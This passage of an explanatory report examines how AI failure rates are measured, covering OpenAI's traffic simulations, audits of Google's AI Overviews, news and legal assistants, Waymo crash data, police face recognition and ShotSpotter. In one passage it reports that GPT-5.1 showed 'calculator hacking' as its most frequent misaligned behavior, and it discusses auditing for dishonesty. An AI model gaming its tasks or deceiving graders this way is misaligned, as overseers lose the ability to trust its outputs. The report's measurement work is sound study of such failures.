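| Extremism | 0% | 4.6 | none |

No single factor converts the failure rate on challenging prompts into the rate in production. Graphic violence has a higher failure rate than sexual content on the challenging prompts but is only an eighth as common in production. A perfect score on the challenging prompts also did not mean that the failure was absent in production. The team estimated production rates from the challenging prompts, using the relationship between the two in earlier models. Its estimate for non-violent crime was 0.7 per 100,000, about a sixteenth of the true rate.

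The two kinds of test gave opposite results for GPT-5.6 Sol on sexual content. On challenging prompts, the share of unsafe answers fell from 5.6 percent for GPT-5.5 to 5.2 percent for Sol. In the simulation, such answers rose by 40 percent, from 0.05 to 0.07 percent of all answers. The rise could be chance, because OpenAI tested many categories at a 10 percent significance level without correcting for their number. But both results could also be right if Sol handles the hardest requests a little better and ordinary ones a little worse.

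For graphic violence, by contrast, Sol's failure rate on the challenging prompts rose from 20 to 29 percent, but the simulation found no significant change. Ordinary traffic contains so few cases that the simulation might have missed even a large increase.

Engineers can use the 5.2 percent rate to check whether the model still has a weakness, and it is also relevant to anyone worried about users who seek out such content. The 0.07 percent rate is better for estimating how many unsafe answers the model will produce, about 70,000 in 100 million. Users may see fewer, because the forecast does not include the filters that ChatGPT applies to the model's output. Neither rate measures how severe the unsafe answers are.

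### What the sample leaves out

The sample in the study is random, but only within part of OpenAI's traffic. Williams and colleagues excluded:

- users who do not allow OpenAI to use their data for improving its models
- Temporary Chats, which ChatGPT does not keep in a user's history
- business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise
- requests through the API, the interface that other companies use to build products on OpenAI's models
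- Codex, OpenAI's coding agent
- conversations with file attachments
- OpenAI's own employees.

They also studied only the Thinking models, which reason before answering. They acknowledge that their rates best represent the traffic that remains.

These exclusions may not matter much for an average over everyday requests, but they probably matter for tail failures, because much of the missing traffic is where errors could do the most harm. A hospital or law firm is likely to use an enterprise account or a product built on the API. Someone who wants help with a blood test or a contract may well attach the file. People who write about an illness, a crime or thoughts of suicide have more reason than most to switch off data sharing. If the excluded traffic were a fifth of the total and had ten times the failure rate of the measured traffic, a measured rate of 10 per 100,000 would correspond to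 a true overall rate of 28 per 100,000.

Some of the exclusions protect privacy, and it would be odd to criticize a company for not reading conversations that users asked it not to use. Others reflect technical limits. Coding agents are hard to simulate because they change files and call outside services, and letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model imitate those systems' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. When the imitating model had access to the original session, the code and past responses, a model classifying sessions as real or simulated did little better than chance. This makes testing coding agents feasible, but OpenAI's employees may give them different work than customers do.

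Even within the sampled traffic, the method misses rare failures. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behavior that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure at that rate would still occur 500 times in 100 million messages. One that happens once in ten million conversations would have about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a sample of a million conversations.

New kinds of failure are even harder, because the team can't specify in advance what the audit should look for. The audit of real GPT-5.4 traffic found none, which the team took as evidence that no new kind of misaligned behavior occurred in more than about 3 of every 100,000 answers. That conclusion assumes that the audit detects any behavior that appears at least ten times in 700,000 conversations. The only evidence for this assumption is that the audit detected calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, the most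 frequent misaligned behavior in the study. The team already knew about that behavior when it ran that audit.

The simulation covers one answer at a time. Simulating several did not noticeably improve the forecasts in early experiments, but the simulation could still miss a harm that builds up over weeks of conversation. The results also depend on when the traffic is sampled. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a given misbehavior often varied more from week to week for one model than from one model to the next, perhaps partly because OpenAI adjusted the models' instructions.

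### A version for outsiders

Auditors without access to a company's traffic can replay public conversations. Williams and colleagues tried this with WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for letting researchers publish their chats. They had three GPT-5 models write new final answers to 100,000 of them and compared the results with the rates in real traffic.

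The estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from OpenAI's own recent data. They were right about which of two models would do better 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The graders used a model's full reasoning to detect dishonesty, but outside auditors usually can't see it. Without it, the average error for the dishonesty categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though that difference could be due to chance.

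An auditor could run the same conversations through several companies' models and compare the results using one grader and one definition of an error. Companies' own figures do not allow this comparison. The conversations came from ChatGPT users, so the results might not predict real traffic as well for other companies. The conversations are also several years old and contain little of the tool use that is now common. A sample of 100,000 is small for measuring the rarest harms. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe answers about self-harm at a rate of 3.7 per 100,000, so an auditor could expect to find about four, too few to tell whether another model was twice as safe.

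## Outside audits of products in use

Outside auditors cannot sample a company's traffic, but they can submit questions of their choice to the live product and grade the answers. Unlike many company tests, these audits cover the whole product, including its filters and default settings. But the resulting error rate applies only to the questions the auditors chose.

### Google's AI Overviews on SimpleQA

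The New York Times asked Oumi, an AI startup, to measure the accuracy of Google's AI Overviews. The newspaper reported that Oumi ran 4,326 searches in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google had moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. The questions came from SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of difficult factual questions. Accuracy rose from 85 to 91 percent.

*Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026), Oumi's own account, bases the February figure on 1,609 overviews, from 37 percent of the 4,326 searches. Oumi left out searches that returned no overview and those where it could not find the exact passages the overview linked to. The margin of error is therefore about ±1.4 percentage points, compared with ±0.9 if all the searches had counted. The omitted searches may also have had a different error rate.

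GPT-5 graded correctness by comparing each overview with the benchmark's answer. An overview passed if it answered the question correctly, even if it also contained a false detail.

A second model, Oumi's own HallOumi++, checked whether the linked passages supported each claim. In February, 39 percent of the overviews were correct and fully supported, while 52 percent were correct but contained at least one unsupported claim. A reader cannot confirm an unsupported claim by following the link, though the claim may still be true.

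News reports said that the share of correct answers without full support rose from 37 to 56 percent between the two rounds. Webb's chart shows that these figures are shares of *all* overviews and cover only the 158 questions with usable overviews in both rounds. Among correct overviews, the share without full support rose from about 42 to 60 percent. With so few questions, the margin of error on that 18-point rise is about ±11 points, so support probably got worse, but by an uncertain amount.

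HallOumi++ may also be too strict. Oumi checked its verdicts by hand on just 25 accurate overviews and found few mistakes. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) compared an earlier public version, HallOumi, with human judgments of 100 statements. HallOumi's verdicts matched the human judgments on 81. In 16 of the 19 disagreements, people found support for the statement and HallOumi did not. If HallOumi++ has the same tendency, Oumi's figures for unsupported claims are too high.

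Google told the Times that the study had "serious holes" because SimpleQA contains incorrect answers and "doesn't reflect what people are actually searching on Google". The incorrect answers can explain only part of the error rate. Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3 percent of SimpleQA's questions were faulty. Even if Oumi had counted an error on every faulty question, removing those errors would raise accuracy only to about 94 percent. Google prefers a corrected version that has about a quarter as many questions, but Webb notes that Gemini models' scores on the two versions differ by only about three points.

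The second objection is stronger. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* points out that the way OpenAI selected the questions raises the failure rate, so AI Overviews may do better on ordinary searches. But SimpleQA excludes questions without a single, settled answer, such as requests for medical advice, and contains no breaking news. The Times describes a man in Toronto who asked when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. The overview said there were no credible reports of his death, above a news headline reporting it. The error rate in ordinary use could therefore be lower or higher than 9 percent.

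### From 9 percent to millions of errors an hour

The Times combined Oumi's error rate with Google's more than five trillion searches a year and concluded that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. The arithmetic is

5,000,000,000,000 × 0.09 ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 51 million.

This assumes that every search produces an overview. *Google’s AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day* (Chandler, 2026) assumes that half do, which gives about 26 million an hour. TechSpot reports more than 57 million, which requires an error rate of 10 percent.

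Even half may be too many. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and found overviews on 13.7 percent of them. The share was 64.7 percent for searches phrased as questions and 9.5 percent for the rest. Half of their searches were about sports, so 13.7 percent is not a reliable estimate for all of Google either, but it shows how much the total depends on this assumption:

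| Searches with an overview | Overviews that are wrong | Wrong overviews per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 57 million |
| 100% | 9% | 51 million |
| 50% | 9% | 26 million |
| 13.7% | 9% | 7 million |
| 13.7% | 1% | 0.8 million |

The 1 percent in the last row is invented, to show the effect if ordinary searches had a much lower error rate. Sampling error matters far less, since an error rate 1.4 percentage points above or below 9 percent would change the second row only to 59 or 43 million.

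Even the lowest total is large, but it counts a wrong date for a museum opening the same as wrong medical advice.

### Google's own figures

Google has not published an error rate for AI Overviews in ordinary traffic. The closest it has come is *AI Overviews*, a 2024 blog post about the product's early failures. Soon after the US launch, users shared overviews that recommended eating rocks and using glue to keep cheese on pizza. Google confirmed that some odd and inaccurate overviews had appeared, but said that many of the circulating screenshots were fake.

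The post says that accuracy was "on par with" that of featured snippets, the passages that Google quotes from web pages above its results, but it gives neither rate. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) later compared AI Overviews with featured snippets on searches about pregnancy and baby care, and found that they were inconsistent with each other in 33 percent of cases where both appeared on the same page. Two products can be equally accurate and still disagree this often if they make different mistakes.

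Google also reported finding a content policy violation on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with an overview. These violations include harmful or obscene content and anything else against Google's policies, so an ordinary factual error would not count. Google did not explain in the post how it looked for violations or how many overviews it checked.

The denominator is also unusual because it counts unique queries, so a question that one person asked has the same weight as one that a million people asked. If failures mostly affect rare queries, this makes failures look more common than they are in traffic. But a harmful answer to a popular query counts only once, no matter how many people see it.

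Google's main defense was that hardly anyone had asked how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread. This is a reasonable argument that the error was rare. But the error happened because almost the only web page on the subject was satire, and other unusual questions could have the same problem. Together, such questions may be common even if each one is rare.

The rocks answer also shows a limit of checking answers against their sources. According to Google, the overview "faithfully linked" to a website that had republished the satire. A grader such as HallOumi++, which checks only whether the source supports a claim, could have passed the answer.

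### Other questions, other rates

Three audits have now measured how often the linked pages support the claims in AI Overviews:

| Audit | Questions | Grading model | Claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webb | SimpleQA | HallOumi++ | 67% |
| Xu and colleagues | Trending searches | Grok 4.1 Fast | 89% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Health questions written for testing chatbots | HallOumi, corrected for its errors | 57% |

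The questions probably explain some of the spread, but the audits also used different graders and gave them different material to read. Xu and colleagues gave their graders the full text of the linked pages, while Oumi used only the linked passages, plus each page's title and address. Agnoli and colleagues excluded factual statements with no link, which made up another 21 percent of all statements.

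The audits by Xu and colleagues and by Oumi differ by 22 points when counted by claim, but their results are close when counted by overview. Xu and colleagues found support for every claim in only 42 percent of overviews, while Oumi found that 39 percent were both correct and fully supported. Xu and colleagues divided each overview into about 13 claims, compared with about three in Oumi's audit.

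Xu and colleagues also found that linked pages contradicted 2.7 percent of claims. They did not collect social media posts and videos, which may have supported some of the other unsupported claims. If every claim that might have had such support did, the unsupported share would fall from 11 to about 5 percent.

The two audits' results for health differ widely. Xu and colleagues found support for 94.8 percent of claims, but their sample had only 74 health overviews, all from trending searches. Agnoli and colleagues used 3,611 questions from HealthBench, an OpenAI test of medical conversations. The median question has 31 words, much longer than a typical search. The results changed little when the researchers reanalyzed only the shorter questions, so length alone probably does not explain the gap.

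HealthBench comes with criteria that physicians wrote for each question, which let Agnoli and colleagues measure accuracy as well as support. They ran the searches in September 2026 and had GPT-4.1 apply the criteria. Several quite different figures describe the same overviews:

| Measure | Overviews with this criterion | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No factually incorrect information | 861 | 93.4% |
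| Urgent enough referral in an emergency | 413 | 94.9% |
| Contains an inaccurate or potentially harmful claim that physicians had named | 2,065 | 22.2% |
| Points earned for completeness | 2,922 | 21.6% |

Google and a critic could truthfully cite different figures, the first and the third respectively. Physicians had listed claims to avoid for only some of the questions, probably those where they expected problems. If no other overview contained such a claim, the rate for all the overviews would be about 13 percent.

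Passing the general check also did not reliably predict passing the specific one. Of the overviews that passed the general check, 28 percent contained a claim that physicians had warned against. One claim on the physicians' list was advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. GPT-4.1 graded both checks, so it sometimes judged an overview free of factual errors and then found an error when given a criterion that described it. Some of the claims it found may have been harmful without being false.

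False alarms may have inflated the 22.2 percent. In a sample of past gradings, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians slightly more often than physicians agreed with one another, but an overview fails if the grader finds any one of the named claims. If the grader wrongly found each claim 2 percent of the time, an overview checked for four claims would have about an 8 percent chance of failing even if it contained none of them.

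Accuracy was unrelated to whether the linked pages supported an overview's statements. Overviews without links scored about as well as those with them. Links are therefore a poor sign of accuracy in health answers, and an auditor cannot check whether the linked pages support an answer instead of checking its facts.

Hu and colleagues took 1,508 pregnancy and baby care queries from a public set of real Bing searches and had people grade the results. The graders judged 97 percent of the overviews relevant, but only 11 percent contained a medical safeguard, such as advice to consult a doctor. A company that measured only relevance would miss how rarely safeguards appeared. Some questions may not need a safeguard, so the 89 percent without one is not an error rate.

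### News questions

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC. In the study, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries put the same 30 questions, drawn from ones audiences had asked, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists did all the grading, rating 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and editorializing.

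The headline result was that 45 percent of answers had at least one "significant" issue. Since an answer fails if it has a significant issue on any criterion, this figure is higher than the rate for any one of them:

| Significant issue | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Sourcing | 31% |
| Accuracy | 20% |
| Context | 14% |
| Any of the five criteria | 45% |

The 45 percent figure is more than double the share of answers with serious factual errors. When minor issues are included, 81 percent of answers had a problem.

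The wording of the prompts may have affected the sourcing result. Each prompt began with a request to use the participating broadcaster's sources where possible, which few ordinary users would make. Gemini had a significant sourcing issue in 72 percent of its answers, while none of the other three assistants exceeded 24 percent. All four received the same request, so it cannot by itself explain the difference, but it may have been harder for Gemini to follow.

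The choice of questions had a large effect. Excluding sourcing, significant issues appeared in 48 percent of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war and 9 percent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The six questions with the highest published rates average 44 percent, and the six with the lowest average 15 percent. An auditor could report either average depending on which real audience questions they chose.

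The broadcasters also have a stake in the result, because they compete with the assistants for readers and want more control over how AI companies use their work. Professional journalists are well qualified to judge news answers, but a strict grader could rate "some" issues as "significant". Strict grading is less of a problem for the comparison over time. In the BBC's own answers, the share with significant issues fell from 51 percent in its first study, published in February 2025, to 37 percent in this one.

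The assistants produced these answers in May and June 2025, so the rates describe products that have since changed. The EBU (2025) said in its press release that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. A more recent test by NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, used questions built from false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines in guarding against foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. Such questions can show whether a product repeats propaganda, but not how often its users encounter it.

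### Legal research tools

Makers of legal research software made stronger promises than Google did. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked legal citations, and Thomson Reuters said its approach avoided hallucinations. Both companies' tools search a legal database and have a language model write an answer from the results.

Magesh, Surani and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, tested these promises in *Hallucination-Free?* (2025). They wrote 202 questions, fixed their method in advance and graded the answers by hand. An answer counted as hallucinated if it was false or cited a source that did not support it. Correct, properly supported answers counted as accurate. Refusals and answers without adequate sources counted as incomplete.

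Lexis+ AI answered 65 percent of the questions accurately and hallucinated on 17 percent. Westlaw AI-Assisted Research, from Thomson Reuters, was accurate on 42 percent and hallucinated on 33 percent. Ask Practical Law AI, also from Thomson Reuters, hallucinated on about 17 percent, but more than 60 percent of its answers were incomplete. Among answers that were either accurate or hallucinated, about 21 percent of Lexis+ AI's and more than 40 percent of Ask Practical Law AI's were hallucinated. Their overall hallucination rates were nearly the same because so many of Ask Practical Law AI's answers were incomplete.

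LexisNexis's promise was about its citations. A tool that links only to real cases but misstates what they decided would keep a narrow version of that promise and still hallucinate by the researchers' definition. A lawyer who read "hallucination-free" in an advertisement would probably not expect that distinction.

The questions were deliberately hard. Some concerned recent changes in the law or differences between jurisdictions, and others contained a false premise, such as that Justice Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*, the same-sex marriage case in which she joined the majority. Thomson Reuters replied that its own tests showed about 90 percent accuracy on questions like those its customers ask. That figure could be right, but outsiders cannot check it without the questions and the grading rules.

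GPT-4, without a legal database, hallucinated on 43 percent of the same questions. The specialized tools hallucinated less often on this set, but none was close to hallucination-free. This comparison is informative even if lawyers usually ask different questions.

### What can be established without traffic

One confirmed failure disproves a claim that a product never fails in that way, even if no one knows how many queries the product handled. The Times describes how Thomas Germain, a BBC podcast host, published a blog post naming himself the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists. A day later, Google's AI answer ranked him first and cited the invented contest from his post. Google replied that most such examples are searches people wouldn't do. But Germain had shown that anyone with a website could plant a false answer, and the same method might work for searches people do make,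 such as those about a company or a medical clinic.

Outsiders can also compare products, or versions of one product, on the same questions. The ranking may change with different questions, so a large difference across several kinds of question is stronger evidence than a small difference on a single set.

With enough questions and good graders, outside auditors can estimate the error rate within a slice, but they cannot combine the slices into a query-weighted rate without knowing each one's share of traffic. In the invented query log, an auditor could find error rates of 0.5, 8 and 20 percent for the three topics. Without the shares, the overall rate could be anywhere between 0.5 and 20 percent. If the company disclosed the shares, the auditor could calculate the overall rate as 1.37 percent, even if the company released no conversations.

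Public data can only partly replace those shares. Xu and colleagues drew their searches from Google Trends, which favors topics of sudden interest, such as a match or a rocket launch. Hu and colleagues note that pregnancy and baby care make up only 0.05 percent of trend episodes, although people search for them every day. They used Bing queries instead, which are more ordinary but come from another search engine and exclude the rarest searches to protect privacy. Public chat logs are a similarly imperfect substitute for a company's current traffic.

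Google tries to block automated searches, so Oumi disguised its software as an ordinary browser, as did Xu and colleagues. Xu and colleagues searched from one US location with no search history, and other users may get different answers. Google can also answer the same query differently seconds later, so an auditor who runs each search once may miss intermittent failures.

Rare failures are the hardest to measure from outside. Xu and colleagues collected 7,583 overviews in 40 days. Even if none had contained a given kind of harmful answer, the true rate could still be as high as about 40 per 100,000, by the rule of three. To support Google's figure of fewer than one violation in 7 million unique queries, an outside audit would need about 21 million different queries that returned an overview, with no violations among them.

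## Field records of driving, face recognition and gunshot detection

Outsiders can count some of the failures of AI products that act in the physical world, because those failures leave evidence. A crash usually leaves damage and a police report, and someone police stop because of a false face match can prove who they are. Calculating a failure rate also requires a denominator, and for these products the choice of denominator can change the rate by a factor of a thousand or more.

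### Driverless cars and their human benchmark

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, publishes its crash rates beside an estimate for human drivers over the same distance. By the end of June 2026 its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver:

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
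| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row is based on very few crashes. Waymo calculates that its cars had 55 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have, which implies about 58 expected crashes and three actual ones. The true reduction could therefore be anywhere from about 85 to 99 percent, which is still large. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to compare deaths alone. By the rule of three, even a record with no fatal crashes would not rule out a rate as high as 1.1 per 100 million miles.

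Results for single cities can be weaker still. Waymo (2026) gives Atlanta as an example in a blog post. Over 5.4 million miles there, human drivers would have had about 1.2 serious crashes, and Waymo's cars had none. But a driver with the average human rate of serious crashes would also have had none about 30 percent of the time. The post's figures for airbag and injury crashes in Atlanta, 94 and 86 percent below the benchmark, are better evidence because these crashes are more common.

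The benchmark starts with police-reported crashes and estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. It covers only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven little. Waymo then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most, since dense areas tend to have more crashes.

Waymo also raises the human injury crash rate to account for crashes not reported to police, which federal researchers estimate are 32 percent of all injury crashes. Without this correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles and the reduction would be 74 percent instead of 82. Waymo doesn't correct the rates for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer in those rows.

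Crash rates also depend on whether they count crashes or vehicles. In 2022, US police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Waymo's rate counts each of its vehicles that crashes, so the human benchmark has to count vehicles too. Using the crash figure instead would nearly halve the benchmark.

Crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo lacks the mileage data to adjust the benchmark for time of day. The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers and people in old cars. That makes it right for estimating the effect of replacing typical driving with Waymo, but it doesn't show whether Waymo is safer than a sober, attentive driver. The age of the cars seems to explain little of the difference in crash rates. In a study with Waymo covering 25 million miles, the insurer Swiss Re found that Waymo had 92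 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90 percent fewer than drivers of newer cars.

These numbers have less independent endorsement than readers might assume. Waymo's method has passed peer review, but the papers are its own research. Waymo's page quotes David Zuby of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, who praises the release of detailed data because it will support independent research, but he does not vouch for the results. Still, anyone can download the crash list and mileage and repeat the calculation, which outsiders cannot do with OpenAI's production figures.

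The percentages also depend heavily on how dangerous human driving is in each city. Waymo's injury crash rate is higher in San Francisco (0.67) than in Phoenix (0.56), but its reduction is larger in San Francisco (90 percent versus 71 percent) because the human benchmark there is more than three times as high. The overall reduction also hides differences between crash types. Injury crashes at intersections were 96 percent below the benchmark, while front-to-rear crashes were only 48 percent below it and made up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. The page does not include information on who was at fault.

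Waymo has also changed which outcomes it displays. Highways News' *Waymo publishes data suggesting its robotaxis are almost four times safer* reports 84 percent fewer airbag crashes, 73 percent fewer injury crashes and 48 percent fewer police-reported crashes over roughly the first 22 million miles. In June 2025, the company narrowed its page to the most severe outcomes, according to its release notes (Waymo, 2025). Police-reported crashes, which showed the smallest improvement, are therefore no longer on the page, though the data can still be downloaded. The change makes sense because driverless car companies must report even minor contact that human drivers would seldom report to the police. In 41 percent of Waymo's reported vehicle-to-vehicle and single-vehicle crashes, the impact changed every vehicle's speed by less than 1 mile per hour.

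Tesla's safety figures have been more controversial, mainly because of their comparison group. For years, the company's quarterly reports compared the miles driven per crash in Teslas using Autopilot, its driver-assistance software, with an average for US vehicles. Critics objected that people use Autopilot mostly on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile, and that Teslas are newer than the average car. A human driver was also supervising Autopilot, so the figures measured the software and the driver together.

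An invented example shows how much the mix of roads can matter. Suppose there are 0.5 crashes per million miles on highways and 2 on other roads, with or without a driver-assistance system. If 90 percent of the miles driven with the system are on highways, the crash rate for those miles will be 0.65 per million. If 30 percent of all driving is on highways, the overall rate will be 1.55. Comparing these two rates would make the system appear to prevent 58 percent of crashes.

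Miles per crash is also awkward for comparisons. Waymo's page gives an example in which one system goes from 750,000 miles per crash to a million and another goes from 250,000 to 500,000. Both gain 250,000 miles per crash, but the first has 25 percent fewer crashes per mile and the second has 50 percent fewer.

### Passing a school bus without a crash

A crash rate does not count dangerous driving that hurts nobody. Drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall*, the school district in Austin, Texas, had videos of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses 20 times between August and December 2025. Education Week (2026) reported that Atlanta's schools recorded nine violations from May 2025 to January 2026. Waymo said it knew of no injuries from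 the problem.

These failures were not especially rare. The 20 violations come to almost one per million miles, even when spread over all of the roughly 21 million miles Waymo had driven in Austin by June 2026. That is nearly twice Waymo's rate of injury crashes in the city.

Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) says that Waymo found a software fault that could make a car slow or stop for a school bus and then drive on. The company updated the software on November 17 and said it believed its cars were now better than human drivers in these situations. Austin's school district reported five more violations in November. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes the district as saying these came after a November 5 letter in which Waymo reassured it that certain software updates were in place. Some or all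 of the five may have happened before the November 17 update. In December, Waymo recalled 3,067 cars for new software.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes another violation on January 12. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It sent a query to a remote human assistant about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. The driving software did not make the decision alone, but the danger to a child in the road would have been the same.

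Five cars with human drivers also passed that bus, which makes Waymo's comparison with human drivers plausible. But investigators looked at this stop because a Waymo car had passed the bus, so we can't use it to estimate how often either group passes stopped buses. Testing the claim would require knowing how many stopped buses each group encountered and how many it passed. Cameras on the buses record the vehicles that fail to stop, but not the total number of encounters.

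### False matches per face and per alert

Police using live face recognition point cameras at a public place, and software alerts officers when a passing face is similar enough to one on a watchlist. London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) had 10 false alerts from more than three million faces, a rate of 0.0003 percent, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The Met's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 arrests over the same period, September 2024 to September 2025.

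If each arrest followed a separate correct alert, there were at least 972 alerts, and at most about 1 percent of them were false. South West Londoner reports a false-alert rate of 0.56 percent for 2025, based on deployment records. A more recent Metropolitan Police statement, *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, reports 12 false alerts from more than three million faces "last year". At a rate of 0.56 percent, 10 to 12 false alerts would mean roughly 1,800 to 2,100 alerts in total.

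The two rates differ by a factor of more than a thousand because the first divides false alerts by all faces scanned, while the second divides them by alerts alone. Almost everyone scanned walks past without causing an alert, and almost none of these people are on the watchlist. The share of alerts that are false equals the false-alert rate per face multiplied by the number of faces per alert, which is around 1,500 for the Met.

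A trial at London railway stations by another force, the British Transport Police, shows how little the rate per face reveals about the alerts:

| Deployment | Faces | False alerts | False alerts per face | Share of alerts that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met, year to September 2025 | over 3,000,000 | 10 | 0.0003% | about 1% at most |
| British Transport Police, to June 2026 | over 330,000 | 1 | 0.0003% | 100% |

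The second row comes from the campaign group Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). Both forces could advertise 99.9997 percent accuracy per face, but the only alert in the station trial was wrong. Liang (2026) reported in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that by September the cameras had scanned more than 500,000 faces, with still only one false match and no arrests directly from face recognition. The error rate per face had fallen to 0.0002 percent simply because more people had walked past.

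The rate per face measures a passer-by's risk of a false match. An officer deciding whether to stop someone needs the rate per alert, because the system has already picked that person out.

Both rates depend on the match threshold, the similarity score above which the software sends an alert. A higher threshold produces fewer false alerts but misses more people on the watchlist. If a force lowered the threshold and the chance of a false alert rose from 1 in 300,000 faces to 1 in 30,000, three million faces would produce 100 false alerts instead of 10. Accuracy per face would barely change, from 99.9997 to 99.997 percent, but with 1,800 correct alerts, the share of alerts that were false would rise from about 0.6 to 5.3 percent. South West Londoner reports that the Met's share of false alerts fell from 87.5 percent in 2020 to 0.56 percent in 2025. Better software, a higher threshold and more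 wanted people walking past could each have contributed.

Neither rate counts misses. If a wanted person walks past and the software doesn't flag them, nobody on the street knows. A controlled test can measure misses by sending people whose faces are on a test watchlist past the cameras. The Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police have tested the technology with the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, but results from such a test apply to the threshold and conditions the testers used.

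Eight of the Met's 10 false alerts involved black people. The Met told the BBC that the sample was very small and that the imbalance was not statistically significant. Its significance depends on the comparison group. Eight out of 10 is compatible with an underlying share of 44 to 97 percent. In the 2021 census, 13.5 percent of Londoners were black, so the imbalance is far too large to be chance when compared with the city's population. It could be chance only if black people made up close to half of the comparison group.

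If the crowds near the cameras had the same racial makeup as London in the census, the false-alert rate was about 2 per 100,000 for black people, roughly 26 times the rate for everyone else. The crowds may have differed from London as a whole, which would change these figures. People on a watchlist are most likely to be confused with others who look like them, so a watchlist with many black people on it could also produce this gap, even if the software were equally accurate for everyone.

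The Met also stresses that none of the false alerts led to an arrest, but a count of wrongful arrests leaves out less severe harms. South West Londoner reports that officers held a man named Thompson for 30 minutes after a false match, demanded his fingerprints and threatened him with arrest, although he had shown them several identity documents.

### Gunshot alerts that nobody disputes

An identity check usually settles whether a face match was right, but it is much harder to establish whether a loud bang was a gunshot. SoundThinking sells ShotSpotter, which uses microphones to detect possible gunfire. Software filters the sounds, an employee listens to those that remain, and the police get an alert if the employee thinks one was a shot.

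ShotSpotter, as the company was then called, advertised 97 percent accuracy with a false positive rate of 0.5 percent. ShotSpotter (2021) had earlier said that the 97 percent came directly from police reports and that its contracts promise customers 90 percent. The company commissioned Edgeworth Economics, a consultancy, to check the claim, and the resulting *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* (2023) confirmed an accuracy of 97.63 percent and a false positive rate of 0.36 percent for 2022, when the system sent 270,367 alerts.

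These figures depend on customers to report errors. When a police department reports one, SoundThinking reviews the case and decides whether an error occurred. Every alert that nobody disputes counts as correct, so a department that never reported a problem would have a perfect score.

Edgeworth Analytics tested for this weakness in its earlier report, *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy* (2022). Excluding the tenth of customers that reported least lowers accuracy for 2019 from 97.39 to 96.65 percent and changes later years less. In another check, the auditors assumed that these customers had reported as often as the customer at the tenth percentile, and accuracy again fell by less than a percentage point. But that customer also reports very little. Both checks compare customers with one another, so neither can detect errors that all of them leave unreported. If every department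 reported only one false alarm in ten, the true false positive rate would be 3.6 percent and the system would still pass.

New York's contract uses a formula that ignores false alarms entirely. New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* gives it as

performance = alerts sent ÷ (alerts sent + missed shootings + shootings wrongly dismissed).

In Manhattan in February 2022, ShotSpotter sent 105 alerts, missed 25 shootings and dismissed 5 others, which gave it a score of 78 percent. The score counts false alerts as successes, so sending 165 more alerts, all of them false, would have raised it to 90 percent, the target in its contract.

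City auditors and critics instead looked at what officers found when they arrived. The Comptroller counted an alert as confirmed if there was physical evidence, a victim, a witness, video, an arrest or an emergency call reporting the shooting. Brooklyn Defender Services, a public defender organization that opposes the system, analyzed nine years of the same police department's records. Matthews, Murray and Dean (2022) cite similar figures from Chicago. In Pittsburgh, the City Controller's *Department of Public Safety ShotSpotter System* (2025) used a much broader definition:

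| Source | Alerts | What counts as a success | Share |
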